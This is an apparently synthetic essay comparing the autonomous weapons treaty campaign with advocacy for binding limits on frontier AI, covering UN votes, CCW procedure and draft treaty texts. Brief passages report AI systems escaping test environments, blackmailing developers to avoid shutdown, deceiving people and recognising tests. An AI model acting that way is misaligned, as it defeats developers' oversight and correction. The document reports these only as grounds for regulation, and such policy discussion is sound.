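# The autonomous weapons treaty campaign as a model for frontier AI treaty advocacy

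## What does each campaign want, and why compare them?

An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Since 2013, Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of non-governmental organisations, has pressed governments for a treaty that would ban some of these weapons and regulate the rest. Most of the world's governments now support such a treaty, but in November 2026 a UN conference in Geneva ended without a decision to negotiate one. Other campaigners have begun to ask for binding international limits on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. They would have to persuade the same governments, and at least one AI safety advocate argued years ago that a weapons treaty would make theirs easier to achieve.

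### Autonomous weapons and the coalition against them

Once someone switches on an autonomous weapon, its sensors scan the surroundings, its software compares the readings with a target profile, and it strikes when the two match. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, distinguishes autonomous weapons from others by whether sensor processing or human input picks the target. The person who launched the weapon may therefore not know what it will hit, or when and where, as the news outlet Anews explained after the Geneva conference. A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous in this sense, because its operator, who may be on another continent, still chooses the target and decides to fire.

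Autonomy in this sense does not require AI. An anti-personnel mine triggered by a pressure plate arguably meets the definition, so some researchers narrow the category. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) deals only with autonomous weapons that use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions. Much military AI also falls outside the category, including software that recommends targets to a human commander. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who spent years lobbying for a ban, wrote in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2022) that he did not want to outlaw every military use of AI, and that some uses, such as better detection of surprise attacks, could do good.

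The coalition formed in October 2012 and launched publicly in April 2013. Human Rights Watch (2013), which announced the launch, was the first coordinator and held the role until 2021. Stop Killer Robots names Amnesty International as a co-founder. Several founding members had campaigned for the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions. Those campaigns belong to a tradition called humanitarian disarmament, which seeks to ban or limit weapons because of the harm they do to people. Stop Killer Robots now has more than 300 member organisations in over 75 countries and a steering committee of twelve, according to its *About Us* page.

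The coalition's demand has changed since its launch in 2013. It first wanted a pre-emptive and comprehensive ban on "fully autonomous weapons", and Human Rights Watch's Steve Goose argued that governments had to ban them before investment and new military doctrine made them impossible to stop. Human Rights Watch (2022) set out a later version with two tiers. States would prohibit systems that target people and systems that inherently lack meaningful human control, the campaign's standard for how much human judgement must remain in a use of force. All other autonomous weapons would stay legal under rules meant to keep a human in control of them.

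The two-tier approach leaves room for weapons that navies already rely on, such as automated defences against incoming missiles. It is harder to sum up in a slogan than a total ban, and it requires drafters to agree on where prohibition ends and regulation begins. The word "pre-emptive" also no longer fits. Stop Killer Robots wrote in its August 2026 briefing, *Taking the next step, protecting humanity*, that armed forces are now deploying autonomous weapons, for example in Ukraine.

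### How states make a treaty on weapons

A treaty, or "legally binding instrument" in UN language, creates legal duties only for the states that join it. A declaration records what governments intend. They can agree on one quickly, because breaking it has political but not legal consequences. Governments that dislike a proposed treaty often offer a declaration instead, so the word "binding" matters a great deal to campaigners.

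States have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which dates from 1980 and has 128 states parties. It consists of a general agreement and separate protocols, each covering one type of weapon, such as mines, incendiary weapons or blinding lasers. The coalition wants a further protocol on autonomous weapons. The 1995 laser protocol was an encouraging example because states adopted it as a pre-emptive ban.

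The CCW operates by consensus, so a decision passes only if no participating state objects. Human Rights Watch's *Support Grows for Killer Robots Ban* describes a 2018 meeting at which 88 states converged strongly on the need to keep some human control over weapons. Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States opposed any new treaty, and the meeting could agree only to recommend more talks the following year. The rationale for consensus is that a weapons treaty achieves little if the states that build the weapons stay out, but the rule also lets the least willing state determine how fast the talks progress.

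Before states can move from discussing a treaty to formally negotiating one, they must adopt a negotiating mandate, a decision that sets out what they will negotiate and usually by when. Since 2017 the CCW's discussions have taken place in a Group of Governmental Experts, whose most recent instructions were to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". Those instructions allowed the experts to draft language for a possible treaty, which they did, but not to conclude one.

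The CCW's Review Conference, held every five years, was the chance to change that. In November 2026 the coalition asked it for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations, and the conference instead extended the experts' work to 2028.

States that want a treaty have ways around a blocked consensus:

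- **Article 8 of the CCW.** Any party can propose a protocol in writing. The UN Secretary-General then asks all the parties for their views, and if a majority agrees (65 or more), he must convene a negotiating conference, which is open to every state. The coalition recommended this as a fallback in its August briefing.
- **The UN General Assembly.** All 193 member states have a vote there and none has a veto. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on draft resolutions each autumn before the full Assembly does. A resolution does not bind anyone to disarm, but the Assembly can use one to open treaty negotiations. In October 2026, according to Anews, 163 states in the First Committee backed a call to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons.
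- **A conference outside the UN.** Willing governments can simply invite one another, as they did for the 1997 landmine treaty.

Stop Killer Robots told governments in August that the choice of route mattered less than getting started. That is true of the timetable but less true of the result, because the route largely determines who takes part in the negotiations and who can block an agreement.

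### What frontier AI campaigners ask for

A model that counts as frontier AI this year may be ordinary in two years, whereas an autonomous weapon remains one however old it gets. Frontier systems are also general-purpose, so the same model that helps a company write software may help an intruder break into a network. Superintelligence is a narrower and still hypothetical category, meaning an AI system that far exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks.

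An open letter in October 2023 called for an international AI treaty with compute thresholds, which are legal limits on the number of computing operations used to train a system. No coalition like Stop Killer Robots has formed around that call. The frontier AI treaty campaigns have no common coordinator or agreed text, and they ask for different things.

The most sweeping demand is for a ban on superintelligence. Andrea Miotti, who runs the non-profit ControlAI, argued for one in the magazine Persuasion in June 2026. He wants the United States to prohibit the development of superintelligence at home and then build an international agreement whose members would each prevent its development on their own territory. Members would deter outsiders with export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation. Miotti argues that prohibition is the only remedy because no foreseeable technical method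 would let people keep control of systems far more capable than themselves. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that the idea has also reached legislatures, with bills in the United States and Britain.

Other advocates want red lines, meaning agreed limits on what AI may do or be able to do, with development otherwise free to continue. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, proposed this to the Human Rights Council in September 2026, addressing the countries that host AI development or sit in its supply chains (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). His examples of AI that is "too powerful" were systems that escape their testing environment or blackmail their developers to avoid shutdown. Like the definition of an autonomous weapon, these examples describe a system's behaviour rather than how it was built.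 They also create a timing problem, since a developer may discover only after training a model that it crosses the line.

A third group of proposals would create an international body to set safety standards and verify that developers meet them. In May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency that could inspect the most advanced AI projects and require audits. Such a body need not forbid anything in advance, but it would need states to grant it access to private companies and their data centres.

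These demands can be combined (a serious ban would probably need inspectors), but each requires a different campaign. A ban on superintelligence most resembles what Stop Killer Robots wanted in 2013, a prohibition on something that did not yet exist. Red lines are closer to that campaign's current position, which is to outlaw some systems and regulate the rest.

### The case for treating weapons as practice

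The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit, has campaigned on both issues. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist with the institute, made the fullest early argument for a link between them. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (2020), he called the governance of autonomous weapons "a dry-run, and precedent, for governance of AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks.

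Aguirre begins with the parallels between autonomous weapons and AGI. In both fields, rivals race because each fears coming second, and safety suffers. Secrecy is likely, and responsibility for what a system does is hard to assign. The danger comes first from systems' incompetence and later from their competence. Governing AGI would therefore require cooperation between adversaries, and the habits and institutions for that take time to develop. He thought existing AI governance bodies could not supply them because they exclude military questions to make agreement easier.

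Aguirre thought autonomous weapons would give military powers a chance to practise coordinating, and he called this "the easiest possible opportunity" for them to succeed. AI researchers overwhelmingly opposed an arms race in these weapons, and few companies yet profited from them. A European poll had found 73 per cent support for a treaty, though he noted that the campaign had commissioned the poll and that public understanding was probably low.

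Six years later, that last claim is the weak point. If autonomous weapons were the easy case, the failure to obtain even a negotiating mandate is bad news for anyone attempting a harder one. A commenter on Aguirre's post had warned that coordination on autonomous weapons only looked easy and would get harder as the weapons became more useful in battle, and the war in Ukraine has proved the commenter right.

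The same commenter also wrote, "We don't want to lay the groundwork for a ban on AGI". He thought the aim should be safe and responsible development, and that militaries that gave up autonomous weapons would lose a chance to learn how to delegate decisions to machines safely. Aguirre answered that the valuable practice lay in deciding jointly which decisions to delegate at all, and that nobody was proposing to ban every autonomous weapon. In 2020 both men could treat a ban on advanced AI as something few people wanted. For campaigners who now want such a ban, the groundwork the commenter warned about may be a reason to support a weapons treaty.

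They also disagreed about which older treaty to learn from. The commenter doubted that anyone had learned much about coordinating on AGI from the landmine treaty. Aguirre replied that the better analogy was the Biological Weapons Convention, which deals with a dangerous technology. The choice matters because the major military powers joined the biological weapons treaty, while the United States, Russia and China stayed out of the landmine treaty.

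### Doubts about the treaty route

Founders Pledge, which advises philanthropists, questioned whether a treaty was worth pursuing even for weapons. Its *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, which Christian Ruhl presented on the Effective Altruism Forum in May 2022, concluded that a formal ban was "not the most tractable solution". It advised donors to concentrate on the states most likely to build and use the weapons, if necessary two at a time, and to fund confidence-building measures, modest steps that reduce the risk of accidents and misunderstandings between rivals. If that is right, frontier AI campaigners who copy Stop Killer Robots would be adopting a poor strategy.

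The outcome in Geneva fits the forecast about tractability. The evidence for the alternative is weaker. In *What happens when war gets automated?*, a 2026 retrospective from Founders Pledge, Matt Lerner credits years of unofficial dialogue for the public commitment by Presidents Biden and Xi to keep humans in control of nuclear launch. Founders Pledge paid for some of that dialogue, so it is assessing its own grants. The commitment is also a declaration by two leaders about one narrow use of AI, although its substance later entered US law. It suggests that quiet talks between rivals can produce some agreement, but not that they can produce binding limits on a technology both sides want.

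Another doubt is whether AGI suits traditional arms control, which usually starts from an object that only armies want. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the fit is poor and proposes new arrangements, including an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian applications. Aguirre concedes part of this in his own list of parallels, where he describes military involvement as inevitable for autonomous weapons but only possible for AGI.

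The AI campaigns may have one advantage. States that resist a weapons treaty expect to gain from the weapons, but Miotti argues that no state, however powerful, has an interest in anyone, itself included, building a system that could overpower its security forces. If governments came to believe this, a superintelligence treaty might be easier to conclude than one on autonomous weapons. But Miotti says most policymakers do not yet take the danger seriously, so the campaign assumes a shared interest that most of them have yet to recognise.

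None of this supports a verdict on the comparison as a whole. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a draft treaty, sensibly argues that precedents are evidence against the claim that regulating AI by treaty is absurd, but don't show that it would go smoothly. It is more useful to ask what each of the autonomous weapons campaign's tactics achieved, what conditions it depended on, and whether frontier AI meets those conditions.

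The coalition's first success shows how the test works. Within six months of its 2013 launch, states had agreed to begin talks in the CCW, according to Human Rights Watch (2017). This quick start depended on an existing convention whose parties met regularly and had added protocols on new weapons before. Frontier AI has no obvious counterpart, so campaigners for a frontier AI treaty must first persuade states to choose a forum or build one. That may not be much of a disadvantage, since less than four years after states agreed to the talks, Human Rights Watch was already complaining that the CCW process was "aiming low and going slow".

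## How did the coalition use the UN General Assembly, and could an AI treaty campaign do the same?

By the end of 2021, states had discussed autonomous weapons in the CCW for almost eight years without opening negotiations. The coalition then also took its case to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Large majorities adopted resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023, 2024 and 2025, but none of the three ordered negotiations. Frontier AI campaigners could take the same route, and the UN has already set up part of the process. However, the United States now openly objects to the UN making rules for AI.

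### Two failures in Geneva

Kahn (2021) reported in *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots* that many governments at the CCW's Sixth Review Conference in December 2021 wanted a ban, but several others, including the United States, Russia, Britain, India and Israel, opposed any legally binding restrictions. Under the consensus rule, any one of them could block a ban. The conference agreed only to keep talking, with no clear objective. The American delegate called this "a dream mandate" because it ruled nothing out. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who spoke for the coalition, called it "a complete failure".

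Verity Coyle of Amnesty International told Kahn that the 60 or so states in favour of a ban should start a parallel process in a forum where a consensus rule could not block the majority. A new forum could also cover policing, which she said lay outside the CCW's mandate. The General Assembly was one possible forum.

Robert Trager, who attended the Geneva talks for the Center for the Governance of AI, expected a country that feared a rival's autonomous weapons to keep the option of building its own. Changing the forum would not remove that fear, and the Assembly's later votes don't prove him wrong. But the campaigners also had a narrower complaint, that a few states could stop all the others from even drafting a proposal.

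The expert group's meeting in May 2023 bore them out, at least by the coalition's account in Stop Killer Robots' *Convention on Conventional Weapons runs out of road* (2023). The chair, Ambassador Damico of Brazil, had circulated a draft report that described autonomous weapons, proposed prohibitions centred on human control and called for rules on development and use. Fifty-two states supported it in a joint statement, and others said it was the least they would accept. On the Thursday evening the chair moved the discussion into an informal meeting with selected states, which continued all Friday until he reopened the formal session ten minutes before its scheduled end. Informal talks then resumed, Russia asked that the non-governmental organisations and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) leave, and the chair agreed over the objections of many delegations. The states adopted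 a report at one in the morning.

The coalition said the paragraph on prohibitions amounted to a rule that states must not use autonomous weapons that they cannot use lawfully, which it called a tautology. The coalition's account of the closed talks is second-hand, and it was an angry party to the dispute. But the process it describes follows from the consensus rule. If a meeting can only issue a report unanimously, states that would be content with no report can wait until the last hour and then set the terms.

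Much the same happened in August 2024. Stop Killer Robots (2024) reported that the group spent nearly three days on how to characterise an autonomous weapon, then received a new version in the final hours, after private consultations with a few states. By then the coalition was asking governments to mandate negotiations through the General Assembly instead of the CCW, though it continued to lobby in both.

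### Three resolutions in three years

The campaign in the General Assembly began in 2022 with a joint statement by 70 states. Austria introduced a draft resolution in 2023, according to the Buddhist organisation SGI, and led the sponsors again in 2024 and 2025. The table lists the votes as yes, no, abstain.

| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | Voted no in the full Assembly | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
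| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia | A report by the Secretary-General |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | Two days of consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | A call to finish the CCW's draft elements "with a view to future negotiations" |

The UN General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), asked the Secretary-General to collect views from governments, the ICRC, civil society, scientists and industry, and to report within a year. It did not mention a treaty, and it named the CCW expert group as the main forum for the work.

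The resolution was easy to support because it was modest. The United States voted yes, although its delegate warned against any "parallel process" that would weaken the expert group, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Russia voted no because it thought the resolution would weaken the group. Its delegate also opposed any treaty or moratorium and argued that autonomous weapons could outperform human operators and make fewer errors. India cast the only vote against a paragraph affirming that international law applies to these weapons. Iran abstained, complaining among other things that nobody had clearly defined the weapons.

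Votes fell from 164 in committee to 152 in the full Assembly mostly because some members were absent. The Assembly's roll call lists 26 members that did not vote. A difference of ten votes from one year to the next is therefore poor evidence that opinion has changed.

The Secretary-General published his report in August 2024. It drew on 58 submissions from more than 73 countries and another 33 from the ICRC and civil society, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). He warned that time was running out for preventive action. The sponsors now had an official document that the Assembly could meet to discuss.

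In 2024, Austria had 26 co-sponsors for the second resolution, including Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Switzerland. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) convened two days of open consultations in New York in 2025. It was also the first of these resolutions to note the Secretary-General's calls for a legally binding instrument.

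The coalition had wanted a negotiating mandate. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) blamed "a small number of highly-militarised states" for demanding changes that narrowed the resolution. Human Rights Watch singled out the United States, which vigorously opposed a mandate but neither voted against the resolution nor abstained. The sponsors had enough votes to overrule the United States, but they chose wording it could accept. The resolution even repeated the sentence that the coalition had ridiculed in Geneva, that states must not use weapons they cannot use lawfully. Moving to the General Assembly had removed the veto, but the sponsors still wanted to keep the support of powerful states.

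Most of the additional abstentions came from countries that feel threatened by Russia. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine voted yes in 2023 but abstained in 2024. Russia's war in Ukraine is the most likely reason. All but Romania and Ukraine have since begun to leave the landmine treaty, citing defence needs and Russia's aggression. But by 2025, only Poland among the six was still abstaining on autonomous weapons.

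In 2025, Austria's group grew to 30 co-sponsors. Colombia, Cuba, Kazakhstan and Venezuela joined, while Norway no longer appeared on the list. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) was the first resolution on these weapons to refer to future negotiations in its operative part, which sets out what the Assembly decides or requests. Other wording became weaker. The 2024 resolution had noted the Secretary-General's appeal to "urgently conclude" negotiations, while the 2025 one noted his appeal to "commence" them. The Assembly encouraged states to hold "further exchanges" but did not order more consultations. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) called the lack of a mandate "extremely disappointing".

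The figure of 164 votes also overstates support for a treaty. States can demand separate votes on single paragraphs, and Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists the results. The paragraph on future negotiations passed by 138 to 5 with 14 abstentions, the lowest yes vote for any paragraph that year. Some of the gap comes from the 20 states that voted on the whole resolution but not on the paragraph, but 138 is still the better estimate of how many governments would openly endorse negotiations in 2025. Only 42 had said at the expert group's session that September that they were ready to begin negotiating on the available text.

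### Why the opposition changed in 2025

The number of states voting no rose only from three to six, but the new no votes included the United States and Israel (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025). Israel had abstained in 2023 and 2024. India, by contrast, had voted no in 2023 and abstained in 2024, but did neither in 2025.

The United States already preferred the CCW in 2023, when it voted yes, so that preference cannot by itself explain the change in its vote. Its *Thematic Discussion on Conventional Weapons* (2025), delivered two weeks before the committee vote, called the expert group "the best forum" for work on autonomous weapons.

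Bjertén and Varella (2025), in *A New World Order Requires Bold Action*, connect the change to President Trump's return. In the same session, the United States demanded votes on resolutions that had passed by consensus for years, and it alone voted against the resolution on the nuclear test ban treaty. It also switched from yes to no on a separate resolution about military AI, proposed by the Netherlands and South Korea. Explaining that vote, its delegates objected to "creating a global governance regime" for a critical technology and called deciding AI's future at the UN "a gross violation of national sovereignty".

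The military AI resolution was mild. The Dutch delegate told the committee that the sponsors had no fixed endpoint in mind, according to an automatic transcript, UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025). The new reference to negotiations in the autonomous weapons resolution may have given the United States another reason to oppose it. But the United States also turned against the military AI resolution, which presumed no treaty, so its main objection was probably to the UN setting rules for AI at all. If so, softer language would not have kept its vote, and the same objection applies with more force to frontier AI, where commercial as well as military interests are at stake.

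### Where the majorities came from

Sympathetic governments held a series of conferences in 2023 and 2024, the first three before any vote in New York. Costa Rica hosted a regional conference in February 2023, another conference followed in Luxembourg, and Trinidad and Tobago hosted a second regional one in September. The Philippines hosted a conference in December, and Sierra Leone hosted one in April 2024. Austria then held a conference in Vienna on 29 and 30 April, which the coalition described as the largest on autonomous weapons outside the UN.

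Regional meetings suited the campaign because many of the states that vote in New York have little influence in Geneva. Some never joined the CCW, and others cannot send specialists to every session. At a conference close to home, where neither Russia nor the United States could block the outcome, a foreign ministry could work out a position with its neighbours before the vote.

Most of the governments that hosted conferences stayed involved. Costa Rica, Trinidad and Tobago, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Austria sponsored the resolutions of 2024 and 2025, though Luxembourg did not. This does not prove that the conferences won them over, because governments that agree to host are usually sympathetic already. Better evidence comes from the campaigners' own tallies of states in favour of a treaty, which rose from some 60 at the end of 2021 to over 90 by May 2023 and more than 120 by May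 2025. The Assembly votes did not grow in the same way. The committee majority was largest in 2023, before the meetings in the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Vienna. The conferences seem to have persuaded governments that already supported action to ask for a treaty, rather than persuading more governments to vote yes.

The New York consultations of 12 and 13 May 2025 opened the discussion to every UN member. Officials from 96 countries attended, including at least two dozen countries outside the CCW, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). Secretary-General António Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric Egger, began the meeting by renewing their call for a treaty by 2026. Delegates raised subjects that the Geneva talks had largely left aside. Algeria argued that autonomous weapons threaten the right to life by taking human judgement out of decisions to kill. Austria, Costa Rica,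 El Salvador and Guatemala, among others, asked who would be legally responsible if a machine killed someone unlawfully.

Russia's delegate complained to the First Committee that November that the consultations had amounted to a limited number of states repeating familiar positions. The criticism was partly fair. Ninety-six countries attended, which is about half the UN's membership and well short of the 166 that had voted to hold the meeting. The consultations had no authority to negotiate, and the Assembly did not order a second round. But they gave states outside the CCW a place in the discussion, and they put ethics and human rights on a UN agenda that Russia could not control by withholding consent.

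### What a resolution can and cannot do

The General Assembly can commission reports and convene governments, as it did during the coalition's campaign when it requested the Secretary-General's report and held meetings in New York. Its votes also put each government's position on public record, which campaigners can cite when they lobby in national capitals.

The fourth power is to open negotiations by majority vote. In 2016 the Assembly voted to negotiate a treaty banning nuclear weapons, although most nuclear-armed states objected. The Assembly can also adopt a treaty by vote after a conference fails to reach consensus on it, as it did with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013. Ten years later, Cuba was still complaining in the First Committee that states had adopted that treaty prematurely and without consensus.

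A General Assembly resolution cannot oblige any state to attend the negotiations, sign the result or change its weapons programme. The Assembly voted to negotiate the nuclear ban treaty, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it, and in 2025, 45 states voted against the Assembly's annual resolution supporting it.

The sponsors of the autonomous weapons resolutions did not use the fourth power in 2023, 2024 or 2025. They wrote each text to complement the expert group's work, and they prioritized broad support over strong content. In committee in October 2026, 163 states backed a call to negotiate, but Russia still blocked a mandate in the CCW the following month.

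Another vote from 2025 suggests that a more demanding text would have received fewer votes. Mexico proposed a resolution demanding continued human control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. It passed by 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions, and France, Britain, Russia and the United States voted against it. The milder resolution on military AI received 167 votes. Nuclear alliances explain some of the difference, so the vote on Mexico's text is an imperfect guide to other subjects. Still, it would be rash for frontier AI campaigners to assume that the 160 states that once voted for a report would also vote for real restrictions.

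### What the UN has already set up for AI

Frontier AI campaigners have no consensus-bound convention to escape, but they do have two new UN bodies, which the Assembly created in August 2025.

The first is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. It reviews research on AI's opportunities and risks and publishes findings that may inform policy but do not prescribe it. The panel cannot propose or draft a treaty, but it can issue authoritative warnings. In June 2026 it warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious ...", according to dpa-AFX. The next month its co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, told governments that tests had shown that frontier models can deceive people and recognise when they are being tested.

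The second is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss AI policy with companies, researchers and civil society. It first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027. It has no power to adopt binding rules or to turn itself into a negotiation. Like the panel, it deals only with non-military AI.

Together, the two bodies provide an official assessment and a meeting open to all UN members, which is roughly what the coalition obtained from its first two resolutions. They are also more durable, since the consultations on autonomous weapons ended after two days, while the Dialogue already has a second date. But neither body grew out of a demand for limits on frontier AI. At the first Dialogue, Guterres called for safety to come first, especially for children. He also called for developing countries to gain access to the technology and for data centres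 to run on renewable energy by 2030. The President of the General Assembly, Annalena Baerbock, spoke about sexual deepfakes. Campaigners who want a ban on superintelligence or agreed red lines would have to compete with these issues for attention.

Either body could lead to negotiations only indirectly. The panel might supply the evidence, and the Dialogue might show that many governments want binding limits. A group of states would then have to propose a separate resolution in the Assembly to open talks, as the supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty have had to do.

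### Would the route work for frontier AI?

An AI treaty campaign could easily start in the General Assembly. A government could propose a resolution asking the Secretary-General to collect views on binding limits for frontier AI, as Austria did for autonomous weapons. It would need diplomats willing to negotiate the wording every autumn and co-sponsors from several regions. The co-sponsors would not have to be technological powers, since most sponsors of the weapons resolutions were not, and a country that builds no frontier models would give up little by voting to restrict them.

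However, many such countries also want the technology, which was less of a problem for the coalition. In the First Committee's debate on military AI in November 2025, Iran's delegate claimed a right for all states to develop and use emerging technologies and warned against a few countries monopolising them. Iran has its own reasons for arguing this, but governments with no quarrel with Washington could say the same about frontier AI, because a treaty that froze development might leave today's leaders permanently ahead. A proposal that offered poorer countries a share of the benefits would probably attract more votes than a ban alone.

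The lack of an existing forum also has advantages. All three autonomous weapons resolutions deferred to the CCW expert group, and both Russia and the United States cited that group as a reason not to act elsewhere. A frontier AI resolution would not have to defer to another forum, though governments could come to cite the Dialogue in the same way. When the First Committee took up military AI in 2025, Belarus wanted to leave the subject to existing bodies, and Russia suggested that another UN commission could hold the same discussion at no extra cost. Governments that dislike a frontier AI treaty could likewise argue for leaving the subject to the Dialogue, and campaigners who praise the Dialogue as a first step should expect those governments to quote them.

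The larger problem for an AI campaign is that the companies training the most capable models are concentrated in the United States and China. An autonomous weapons treaty might restrain a good number of states even without the great powers, because many states can build these weapons. A vote of 164 to 6 would be a weak result for a frontier AI resolution if the United States were among the six. China abstained on autonomous weapons in all three years but voted for the military AI resolution in 2025, so it would not necessarily oppose a frontier AI resolution.

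Copying the coalition's method exactly would also be slow. The coalition took three years to go from requesting a report to winning a committee majority for negotiations, and several generations of frontier models can appear in that time. Since the panel has already reported and the Dialogue is meeting, an AI campaign could skip the first two steps and propose a negotiating mandate immediately. It would win fewer votes than Austria did, perhaps closer to the 118 for Mexico's nuclear resolution, but it would find out much sooner which governments are prepared to negotiate.

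## What do the published treaty elements say, and how do frontier AI drafts compare?

Governments want some idea of what a treaty would contain before they agree to negotiate it. In September 2026, the parties to the CCW adopted a set of elements for a possible instrument on autonomous weapons. The text kept the principle of human control but lost much of what the coalition, Human Rights Watch and the ICRC had asked for. Frontier AI campaigners already have a longer and more precise draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. But no government is known to have offered it as a basis for talks.

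### Three versions of the two-tier approach

Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch and the ICRC all build their two tiers on a general duty to keep the use of force under human control. *Box I* (2025), a Stop Killer Robots statement to the expert group, urged states to keep the definition broad, since neither tier covers a weapon that falls outside it.

All three organisations would ban autonomous weapons that target people, and the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes wording for the ban. The ban would cover any weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. The quoted phrase closely follows the landmine treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine, which many governments already have experience applying.

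The ICRC gives several reasons. It finds it hard to picture realistic combat in which such a weapon could be used without risking a breach of the law, because it might strike civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Armed groups and criminals might also acquire the weapons, as might police forces, which human rights law allows to use force only as a last resort.

The organisations define their other prohibition differently. The coalition and Human Rights Watch would ban systems that people cannot meaningfully control. The ICRC would ban unpredictable systems, whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit. The two categories overlap, since nobody can control a weapon without knowing roughly what it will do. But a drone that reliably destroyed every truck in a valley for a week would be predictable even though no person would decide whether to attack each truck.

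The ICRC deals with such cases through its second tier. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, it proposes limits on the types of targets and on the area, duration, situations and scale of use. It would also allow attacks only on "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. Unlike a tank, a civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries soldiers and then go back to carrying civilians before a weapon strikes.

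The coalition and Human Rights Watch would also remove the word "lethal" from the UN's name for these weapons. The coalition told the expert group that lethality is an effect of a weapon, not a characteristic. The change would matter if a government tried to exempt a system by claiming it was built to disable vehicles or injure people.

### The rolling text

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the UN expert group (GGE on LAWS), introduced the rolling text in 2024 and presented it as a synthesis of states' proposals. The group spent most of its thirty days of formal meetings over three years revising it. The version of 18 December 2025, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), has five parts, called boxes, and opens with a warning that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed.

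Box I defines the weapons as systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator stepping in. A system still counts if a person set the target parameters beforehand, or if it only damages objects. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reported that In den Bosch had put the word "identify" back into this version and that some observers objected. Each task added to the definition makes it easier for a government to argue that its own weapon falls outside it.

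Box II restates existing law. International humanitarian law, which governs how armed forces fight, applies to autonomous weapons and imposes duties on states and people, not on machines.

Box III contains both tiers. It prohibits the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, or whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires. It also prohibits attacks on civilians and bars states from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons they could not use lawfully. Human Rights Watch complained that these paragraphs mostly repeated rules that already bind every army, and wanted specific bans on targeting people and on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control.

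The regulations in Box III are more original. They call for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", the expert group's replacement for the campaign's phrase, and list ways to achieve it:

- A responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and gives due regard to ethics.
- Limits on the types of targets, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks.
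- A bar on the system significantly changing its own mission, including through machine learning while in use.
- A means of deactivating the weapon in time, or of making it destroy or disable itself.
- A defined perimeter, with only military objects as targets.

Human Rights Watch said it did not mind which term states used for human control, as long as the text described that control properly. This was a sensible concession, because a commander can learn far more from the measures that describe this control than from the adjective "meaningful".

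Civil society groups criticized one paragraph in Box III because it let states keep unlawful weapons for training and for developing countermeasures. In den Bosch said he had taken the exception from the Convention on Cluster Munitions. According to Acheson, critics replied that the convention also requires states to report what they keep, and that the rolling text had left this requirement out.

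Box IV recommends legal reviews, realistic testing and training throughout a weapon's life. States should also reduce bias in data and "automation bias", people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Most of these measures are things states "should" do, and Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) asks for them to become legal duties. Box V keeps responsibility with people and states, and requires states to investigate incidents that may have involved violations of humanitarian law.

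### What states cut in September 2026

In den Bosch circulated a draft of the group's final report in July 2026. The ICRC urged states to treat it as a baseline, and on 1 September Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch asked them to adopt or strengthen it (Human Rights Watch, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts*, 2026).

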